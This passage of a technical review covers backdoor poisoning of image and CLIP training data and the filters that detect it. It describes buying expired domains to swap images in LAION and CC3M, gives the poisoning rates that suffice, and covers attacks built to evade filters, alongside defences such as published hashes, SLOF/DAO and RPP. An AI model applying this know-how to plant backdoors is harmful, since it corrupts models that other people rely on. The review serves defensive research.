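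Carlini and colleagues tested a related attack without changing any captions. They chose LAION-400M links that had suitable captions and that an attacker could have bought for $1,000, replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model assigned one particular picture to the class they had chosen. This attack has no trigger and affects only that picture, which makes it much easier than a backdoor. In the 2021 experiments, such an attack succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs among three million. The test therefore shows that replacing images at bought links can alter a model, but not that replacing 1,000 is enough to plant a patch backdoor.

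### Has anyone done this?

As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale collection. They looked for signs of one by searching for domains that had changed owners since a collection's release and now served different pictures. In CC3M, for which they had the original images, they compared the pictures by appearance and found only one such domain among those with more than ten images. Its new owner, a domain trader, returned an advertisement for every picture.

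LAION-400M was harder to check. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images had changed, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. Carlini and colleagues inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is weak evidence that no attack had taken place, because the search left most of the changed domains unchecked and could not have found poisoned images published before the collection was made. It also cannot rule out later attacks.

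### Checking that images have not changed

The study's proposed defence is for maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. The downloading program computes the hash of each image it receives and discards any image whose hash does not match the published one. An attacker who buys a domain can then remove images from the collection but cannot replace them.

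After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, those of six of the ten collections began to publish hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION's five-billion-image set. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three other collections released in 2023, after the study first appeared, had no hashes. Hashes are also of little use if nobody checks them. Two of the face collections already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection checked them.

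The check also discards a lot of usable data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A strict check would discard them all. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

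Hashes also do not help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash. The defender then needs a filter that examines the images themselves.

### Why rare poisoned images stand out

Captioned images are not sorted into classes, so Huang and colleagues look for images with unusually distant neighbours in the embedding space instead of comparing images within a class. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, divide the data into random batches of 2,048 pairs, and compare each image with the others in its batch, using the caption embeddings as well.

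In the full data set, the poisoned images form a tight cluster far from the clean ones because they all contain the same patch. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 images contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image has about an 80% chance of being the only one in its batch. When it is, its nearest neighbours are clean images far away, while a clean image usually has other clean images nearby.

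The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) turns this into a score. Let k-dist(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. The score is the average, over the k nearest neighbours o of q, of the ratio between their distances:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o).

A score near 1 means q is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a high score means it is much more isolated. For example, suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with clean images at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a poisoned one at 10, and let k be 2. The two nearest neighbours of the poisoned image are at 4 and 3, so its k-dist is 7. The image at 4 has a k-dist of 2, and the image at 3 has a k-dist of 1. The poisoned image's score is therefore (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25. The clean image at 2 scores 1, and the one at 4, on the edge of the group, scores 2.

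Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) also accounts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of points within reach on a line but quadruples it on a flat surface, so a point that is twice as isolated on a surface has surroundings four times as sparse. DAO therefore estimates the local dimension around each neighbour from the data and raises that neighbour's ratio to that power. If the ratios in the example came from points on a surface, the poisoned image would score (3.5² + 7²)/2 = 30.6 and the clean image on the edge would score 4. SLOF is the special case in which the dimension is 1 everywhere.

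Both scores could fail at higher poisoning rates, because poisoned images in the same batch become one another's close neighbours. SLOF with k = 16 failed this way at a rate of 10%, where it was not much better than guessing. Raising k to 256 solved the problem, because a batch at that rate contains only about 205 poisoned images, so each one's neighbours must include clean images. However, SLOF with k = 16 still worked almost perfectly at 5%, where a batch should contain about 100 poisoned images, so rarity within the batch cannot fully explain why the detection works.

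### Detection results

Huang and colleagues tested these scores on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could still download. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives results for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR without a filter | Anti-backdoor learning | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP | SLOF |
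|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 27.9% | 97.2% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 46.9% | 97.1% |
| Blended picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 60.1% | 99.6% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| Wave pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 56.9% | 99.1% | 82.2% | 99.7% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 61.7% | 98.3% | 46.4% | 99.6% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 53.2% | 95.3% | 78.1% | 98.7% |

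Anti-backdoor learning, the filter for labelled data that flags examples with unusually low loss, failed in every case. For the plain patch it was worse than guessing, because poisoned images tended to have a higher loss than clean ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is noisy because it depends on which other pairs are in the same batch.

Cognitive Distillation, another method for labelled data, finds the smallest part of an image that gives the same output as the whole. It did well except when the poisoned images had correct captions. SafeCLIP, a training method for CLIP with its own detection step, was much less consistent than SLOF.

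DAO uses a more elaborate formula than SLOF, but its AUC was within 0.04 percentage points of SLOF's in every ResNet-50 test on CC3M. Even the plain distance to the 16th neighbour scored 99.75% for the patch. Detection therefore depends mostly on how isolated the poisoned images are, and little on the exact formula.

Even with an AUC of 99.9%, a filter can flag many clean images when poisoned ones are this rare. To catch 95% of the images with the plain patch, SLOF would have to remove 0.25% of the clean images. It would discard about 5,700 clean images along with 219 of the 230 poisoned ones, so only about 4% of the removed images would be poisoned. For the patch with correct captions, catching 95% of the poisoned images required removing 11.2% of the clean ones, or about 258,000.

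Detection also depends on the choice of network. With a vision transformer as the image encoder and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, SLOF's AUC for the patch was 96.4%, and catching 95% of the poisoned images would have meant removing 22.9% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using a ResNet-50 for detection and then training any other network on the cleaned data. Tejankar and colleagues had to do the reverse in one PatchSearch test, where the transformer was the better detector.

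The results also depend on the collection. SLOF's AUC for the patch was 99.5% on CC12M and 93.7% on RedCaps, another collection of images and captions. The patch with correct captions, the counterpart of a clean-label attack, was harder to find on both, with an AUC of just under 90%.

### Retraining on the cleaned collection

To test the complete defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Each cell shows clean accuracy on ImageNet followed by the ASR.

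| Trigger | Trained on poisoned data | Trained after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 17.0%, 100% | 16.2%, 0.0% |
| Patch, correct captions | 17.1%, 95.0% | 16.7%, 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 16.8%, 75.9% | 15.8%, 0.6% |
| Wave pattern | 16.3%, 67.3% | 16.4%, 0.2% |
| Photo filter | 16.7%, 78.7% | 16.1%, 9.6% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 16.2%, 74.7% | 16.4%, 15.0% |

The filter eliminated both patch attacks but left a usable backdoor in the last two rows. Adding a training task that compares images with one another reduced the ASR in those rows to 0.3% or less. Removing 1% of the pairs was enough for the plain patch.

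Clean accuracy changed little, although the filter discarded about 230,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of useless material in web collections. But these models learned from so few pairs that they are far weaker than OpenAI's CLIP, with about 17% accuracy compared with 76%. The tests therefore do not show that a much better model would lose as little accuracy.

Scoring the whole collection took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for anti-backdoor learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. None of these times includes training the first CLIP model, which takes about 100 GPU hours, or roughly a day on four GPUs. As with PatchSearch, the defender then has to train a second model, which takes nearly as long.

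Kuniyilh and Machacy warn that defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Huang and colleagues tested one such attacker, who controls the training and adds a penalty for high outlier scores on poisoned images. SLOF's AUC rose slightly, to 100%. They explain that an image can imitate the density of one set of neighbours, but each random batch gives it a different set. Controlling the training makes this attacker stronger than a real data poisoner in one respect, but the test did not cover an attacker who designs the images or captions to avoid detection.

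### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also applied DAO to CC3M without adding any poison and examined the highest-scoring images. Some were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. Websites had substituted them for the originals, while the original captions stayed in the list. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these, about 0.03% of the collection, or three times the poisoning rate that was enough for the patch attack.

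They suspected that these pictures had accidentally planted a backdoor and tested this by searching for a trigger. The search adjusts a pattern and a mask, as in the patch formula, so that images with the pattern have embeddings close to that of the cake caption. It also penalises large masks to keep the pattern small. On their own CC3M model, the recovered pattern had an ASR of 92.4% on ImageNet test images. On a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, a pattern recovered in the same way had an ASR of 98.9%.

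Such a search might produce a successful pattern for any caption, even without a backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice on their own model with the caption "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns had ASRs of only 45.4% and 13.1%. However, the shark searches began with random values, whereas the cake search began with a real cake picture covering the whole image. The cake search therefore only had to shrink a pattern that presumably already matched its caption. A fairer control would have started from a picture of a shark.

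The cake is also a less clear-cut trigger than a checkerboard, because "birthday cake" is a partly correct label for a picture that contains a cake. The evidence for a backdoor is that the pattern overrides everything else in the picture. The evidence for the public model has a further gap, because its developers trained it on CC12M, whereas the count of 798 pictures comes from CC3M.

The finding still makes it plausible that a trigger can arise without an attacker when a web collection contains hundreds of similar pictures with the same caption. An attacker could then look for such triggers in a public model without poisoning anything. A defender who finds a suspicious group of images also can't conclude from their outlier scores that someone planted them.

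## When does filtering fail?

Few filters find every poisoned image. The way the developer trains the final model determines whether the missed images can still plant a backdoor. The following calculation uses figures from the published studies but does not appear in any of them.

The main PatchSearch tests used about 650 poisoned images in a set of 127,000. A filter with 98% recall would miss 13 of them, or 0.01% of the set. Those 13 should be harmless, because in Saha and colleagues' tests with MoCo v2, the attack had almost no effect even at 0.05%. At the same poisoning rate of 0.5%, a set of three million image-text pairs would contain 15,000 poisoned pairs, and a filter with 98% recall would miss 300, again 0.01% of the set. With 300 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis's attack on a CLIP model worked about half the time, and Huang and colleagues later reached an attack success rate of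 100% with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned.

If the poisoning rate is ρ and an attack stops working below a rate of τ, the filter needs a recall of more than

1 − τ/ρ.

For the unlabelled images, with ρ = 0.5% and τ = 0.05%, the required recall is 90%. For the image-text pairs, a recall of 99.5% would still leave 75 poisoned pairs, and Carlini and Terzis found that with this number the effect was weaker in large collections but still present. Labelled data can also require a high recall. About 75 mislabelled images were enough to plant a backdoor in CIFAR-10, so if 5,000 images were poisoned, a filter would need to find more than 98.5% of them.

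The calculation assumes that all poisoned images are equally harmful. The danger is smaller if the filter mostly misses images that have little effect on the model, such as those with a partly hidden patch. An attacker also doesn't need 15,000 poisoned pairs to backdoor CLIP. If the collection contains only 300, a filter with 98% recall leaves six.

### The conditions each filter depends on

A filter's recall can also collapse altogether if the data does not meet the conditions its designers had in mind.

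| Filter | Works only if | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | The trigger is a patch smaller than the object, and the first network reacts to it | The trigger covers the whole image, the search window is the wrong size, or the backdoor is weak |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Poisoned images form a small, distinct group within their class | The network has only partly learned the trigger, or poisoned images outnumber clean ones in the class |
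| Anti-backdoor learning, HARVEY | The network learns poisoned images sooner than ordinary ones | Clean images are just as easy to learn, or the training loss is noisy, as with image-text pairs |
| SCR | There is one target class, and the reference images are clean | The attacker poisons most classes, or poison gets into the references |
| SLOF, DAO | Each poisoned image has mostly clean neighbours | Poison is so common that an image's nearest neighbours are also poisoned |
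| *SAGE* | The confirmed poisoned images resemble the rest | The poisoned images vary widely |

Tejankar and colleagues state the first condition for PatchSearch and warn that it may limit the filter against future attacks. PatchSearch can fail even when this condition is met. Noisy Alignment, for example, evaded the filter using an ordinary coloured square as its trigger.

A defender can sometimes avoid one condition by accepting another drawback. For example, the defender could run SCR without its class comparison to catch an attack on many classes, but this removed about half of the clean images in tests by Yang and colleagues.

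### Data sets with classes of unequal size

Most tests so far used data sets whose classes are equal or nearly equal in size, which is unusual outside the laboratory. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, where healthy cases can outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one. Its filter, also called RPP, adds random noise to each image and flags those for which the network's predicted probabilities hardly change.

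One experiment used a version of CIFAR-10 with one class at full size and the other nine reduced. The attacker put the patch on images from the small classes and labelled them as the large class. The table shows the recall of five filters at each ratio of largest to smallest class size.

| Filter | Equal classes | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
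| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 55.6% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 86.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Confusion Training | 93.9% | 75.1% | 68.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RPP | 98.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 83.3% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the filters relying on statistics for whole classes or the whole data set. Large classes dominate these statistics, and small classes have too few images for the statistics to be reliable. Confusion Training, for instance, relies on clean images being hard to fit, but if nearly all images belong to one class, the network can fit the clean ones by always predicting that class.

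Part of the decline may instead come from the smaller data set. Cutting nine classes to 25 images each reduces the data set from 50,000 images to about 5,200, so the same poisoning rate leaves far fewer poisoned images to find. The comparison also favours RPP somewhat, because its designers ran the other filters at their recommended settings without adjusting them for unequal classes.

Class imbalance also helps the attacker. On MNIST, Lin and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images fixed and found that the attack success rate rose with the imbalance ratio. They explain that a network trained on imbalanced data already tends to predict the largest class, so the attacker needs fewer poisoned images to make it misclassify others as that class.

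### Attacks designed to evade filters

Tests on standard attacks can overstate a filter's value, because an attacker who knows about the filter can design the poison to avoid it.

- On CIFAR-10, an attack called Adap-Blend cut recall to 40.8% for Beatrix, 1.0% for FLARE and zero for Confusion Training, although Yang and colleagues report that SCR still found 98.6% of the poisoned images.
- A related patch attack left activation clustering with a recall of 91.7% on CIFAR-10 with equal classes, but only 20.7% when one class was twice as large as the others.
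- Against one attack designed specifically to evade RPP, the filter's recall was 99.7% with equal classes and 46.5% at a ratio of 200.
- A second attack on RPP lowered its recall to 90.0% with equal classes and 59.7% at a ratio of 200.

The results depend heavily on class balance. RPP performed well against both of the attacks aimed at it when the classes were equal in size. Its performance dropped mostly when class sizes were unequal, a setting where its recall was already lower for an ordinary patch.

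A filter may survive such a test only because the test was easy. RPP's designers devised both attacks on their own filter, and an outside attacker may find a stronger one. Lin and colleagues state that they do not claim robustness against every attack of this kind. They also exclude attackers who can poison the trusted images, which several filters could not withstand.

### Can a filter tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

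Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can detect backdoors in general, because without some knowledge of how the data is structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the images.

Suppose 500 bird photographs in a training set have the same small yellow square in one corner. An attacker may have pasted it there, or the photographs may all come from a website that marks its bird pictures this way. The pixels and labels could be identical in both cases. A filter that uses only this data must treat both cases the same way, so it will either keep the attacker's images or remove the legitimate ones.

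This argument is sound, but it only concerns where the square came from, and a defender may not need to know that. A network trained on the photographs would learn to rely on the square wherever it came from, and anyone who noticed could exploit it. Removing such images can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody planted them. The birthday cake pictures in CC3M may be a real example, since they seem to have produced a trigger without an attacker.

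The argument also does not apply to a defender with outside information. A hash published before the attack would show that the bird photographs had changed, and a set of trusted bird pictures would show whether the square is common in clean data. Tests suggest that trusted images can help against BAAT, an attack that uses ordinary-looking attributes of an image as its trigger. SCR, which compares each image with trusted ones of the same class, found all of the poisoned images on each of three data sets, while PSBD and FLARE found at most 0.4%. PSBD also had trusted images, however, so having them does not guarantee success.

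Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every existing defence depends on assumptions, many of them unstated. They propose their own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. The defender then has to find the strongest feature and the images that contain it, without deciding whether the feature is natural. The researchers define this assumption formally, derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees from it, and report that the algorithm works in practice.

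The assumption is plausible for an ordinary patch attack, because a patch that makes the network ignore a clearly visible object must have a very strong influence. It is doubtful for weaker backdoors. PatchSearch similarly ranks patches by their influence on the network, and only about half of its top 20 images were poisoned when the backdoor was weak.

A clean data set also has a strongest feature, and a defender who always removed the images containing it would damage clean data. The method therefore needs a way to recognize when no feature is strong enough to be suspicious, which may be difficult because natural features can be very strong. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes small patches that act like triggers in networks trained on clean data, including a VGG16 model, and argues that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.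 However, the paper found these patches by searching trained models. Such a patch may exploit a weakness in the network without matching any group of training images, in which case a filter would have nothing to remove.

The negative result therefore holds for a filter with no outside information. The positive result requires the backdoor to be the strongest feature, which the defender cannot confirm from the data without already knowing which feature is the backdoor.

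### Filtering and robust training

A developer could also try to train a network that ignores the trigger without first finding the poisoned images. Huang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Manoj and Blum (2021) that, under mild assumptions, training a robust model on data that contains a backdoor is equivalent to detecting and removing the backdoor data.

In a dirty-label attack, if a filter removes all the poisoned images, ordinary training produces a network without the backdoor. Conversely, a network that has learned to ignore the patch can help identify poisoned images. It will classify a patched frog as a frog, so if the label is "bird", the mismatch makes the image suspicious.

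The second step works only if the poisoned image has a false label. In a clean-label attack, the robust network would classify the patched bird as a bird, which matches its label, and unlabelled images have no label to compare with the network's prediction. This reasoning therefore does not extend to the attacks that PatchSearch was designed for. i-CutMix, for example, greatly weakened the backdoor in unlabelled training but did not identify any poisoned images.

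An equivalence between detection and robust training also does not show that either is possible. If Khaddaj and colleagues are right that detection needs assumptions about the data, then robust training needs them too wherever the equivalence holds. Huang and colleagues use the equivalence to justify filtering image-text pairs, but the evidence that their filter works comes from their experiments.

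### What RPP guarantees

RPP, published in February 2026, is unusual in offering mathematical guarantees. Lin and colleagues describe it as the first certified method for detecting poisoned training images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, makes three noisy copies of each image, and computes

score(x) = the average over the copies of max |p(x) − p(x + noise)|,

where p is the list of class probabilities and max picks the class whose probability changes most. An image of a bird might go from 90% "bird" to 40% when noise is added, giving a score of at least 0.5. If the image contains a trigger, the network should remain confident and the score should be close to zero.

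To set the threshold, the defender computes the same score for 100 clean images, called the calibration set, and uses the sixth-lowest score. The filter removes every training image that scores at or below this threshold.

The first guarantee limits the false removal rate. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the 100 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 6/101 chance, or 5.9%, of falling among the lowest six. Lin and colleagues state the limit as 6%. This guarantee is standard and requires no knowledge of the attack.

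However, the limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. By the paper's formula, the false removal rate for a single set of 100 images has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, so the rate will exceed 6% for many sets. Lin and colleagues checked the limit by drawing calibration sets 300 times from 1,000 clean images and testing on the remainder. They report that 95% of the draws had a false removal rate of at most 4.0% to 5.5%, depending on the class ratio. Even these upper values are below the average of 5.9% that the formula predicts, and the paper does not explain why.

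The rates were often much higher on the data sets that Lin and colleagues filtered. Depending on the class ratio, RPP removed 5.9% to 29.6% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 and 2.0% to 31.2% of those in a 50-class version of Tiny ImageNet. The guarantee does not apply if the calibration images differ from the training images, and one difference is class balance. When they gave the calibration set the same balance as the training set, the rate was only 1.7% to 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet, but it was still 7.3% to 13.7% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The rates may also be higher because the network was trained on the images being filtered but not on the calibration images, which could make its predictions steadier on the training images.

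The second guarantee concerns recall. The theorem states that RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if the size of its trigger is at least

σ (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. The network gives the target class a probability of p when the trigger is present. For noisy copies of the image without the trigger, it predicts the target class with probability at most q. The poisoned image's score is at most ζ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the required size is 1.26.

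The published proof does not establish this guarantee. It shows that the score of a poisoned image is at least

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + size/σ).

If the score is no higher than ζ, the trigger must have at least the stated size. A guarantee of detection requires the converse, that a trigger of this size always produces a low score. Suppose the trigger in the example has a size of 10, but noise reduces the probability of the target class from 0.99 to 0.2. The trigger meets the theorem's size bound, but the score is at least 0.79, so RPP would keep the image at a threshold of 0.5.

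The theorem could instead be read with ζ as a known upper limit on the score. Every poisoned image is then detected if the threshold is at least ζ, but only because this reading assumes what the theorem was meant to prove. In practice, Lin and colleagues set ζ equal to the threshold they obtain from the clean images, and that threshold does not limit the scores of poisoned images. The calculation also requires knowing the trigger and the target class, so a defender could not use it to certify a real data set.

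The recall figures for RPP are therefore measurements, like those for other filters. Lin and colleagues ran the certification tests only on the BadNets patch and a blended trigger, and report a recall of 90.4% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% to 96.7% on the ImageNet subset. These figures apply only to the attacks tested, whereas a valid certificate would cover every trigger that met its condition, including untested ones.

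RPP finds most poisoned images when classes are equal in size, but fewer when they are not. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, its recall was between 89.0% and 98.8% with equal classes, and between 41.5% and 83.3% at a class-size ratio of 200. Like PatchSearch, RPP also needs a first network that has learned the backdoor well. On MNIST with equal classes, it found 97.2% of the poisoned images when the attack success rate (ASR) was 90.5%, but only 73.1% when the ASR was 52.3%. Lin and colleagues consider a defence unnecessary below an ASR of 50%, but a much lower ASR may be enough for an attacker who can try several images.

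RPP needs only modest computing time. On one Nvidia A100, training the first network on CIFAR-10 took 9.6 minutes and checking an image took 0.016 seconds, or about 13.5 minutes for all 50,000. The larger drawback is the loss of clean images. Because the threshold always lies among their lowest scores, RPP can be expected to remove about 6% of a data set that contains no poison, or 3,000 images from CIFAR-10. SCR, which also needs trusted images, removed none.

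### Which clean images does a filter remove?

A filter is more likely to remove a clean image if the image is unusual, because unusual images can look like poison. SLOF gives a high score to any image that is far from its neighbours, whether it contains a trigger or is one of the few pictures of a rare animal.

In the version of CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 200, each small class has 25 images. A filter that removed one of these classes would have a false removal rate of only 0.5%, but the final network could not recognise that class.

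Filters differ in which clean images they tend to remove by mistake. SCR's mistakes are mainly in the target class. When classes are unequal in size, RPP may be more likely to remove clean images from large classes than from small ones, because a network that tends to predict the largest class will often keep doing so when noise is added. Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for the many false removals by SCALE-UP, which also looks for steady predictions. They say STRIP, which filters images by how uncertain the predictions are, is likely to remove clean images from small classes.

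Huang and colleagues found that removing 10% of the pairs in CC3M had little effect on average ImageNet accuracy. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the average would barely change even if the model could no longer recognise five of them.

Yang and colleagues did measure accuracy on one class separately, the target class. The table shows their averages over the attacks they tested.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
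|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 92.8% | 87.0% | 82.0% |
| Poisoned, all poisoned images removed | 95.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Poisoned, filtered by SCR | 93.0% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Poisoned, same number of images removed at random from each class | 92.6% | 74.8% | 67.6% |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, leaving most of the poisoned images in the training data lowered target-class accuracy by 12 to 14 points compared with clean data. SCR's removal of clean images hardly lowered it relative to the same baseline.

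The smaller differences are uncertain. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. The small sample may also be why the networks trained on never-poisoned data did worse on the target class than those trained after exact removal, which is otherwise hard to explain.

Each of these figures also covers a whole class of hundreds or thousands of training images, so they do not show whether SCR removed the more unusual ones. A filter could delete every penguin picture from the class "bird" with little effect on the accuracy for birds. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative calibration images could make RPP's false removals uneven, especially for underrepresented groups, but they report the false removal rate only for whole data sets.
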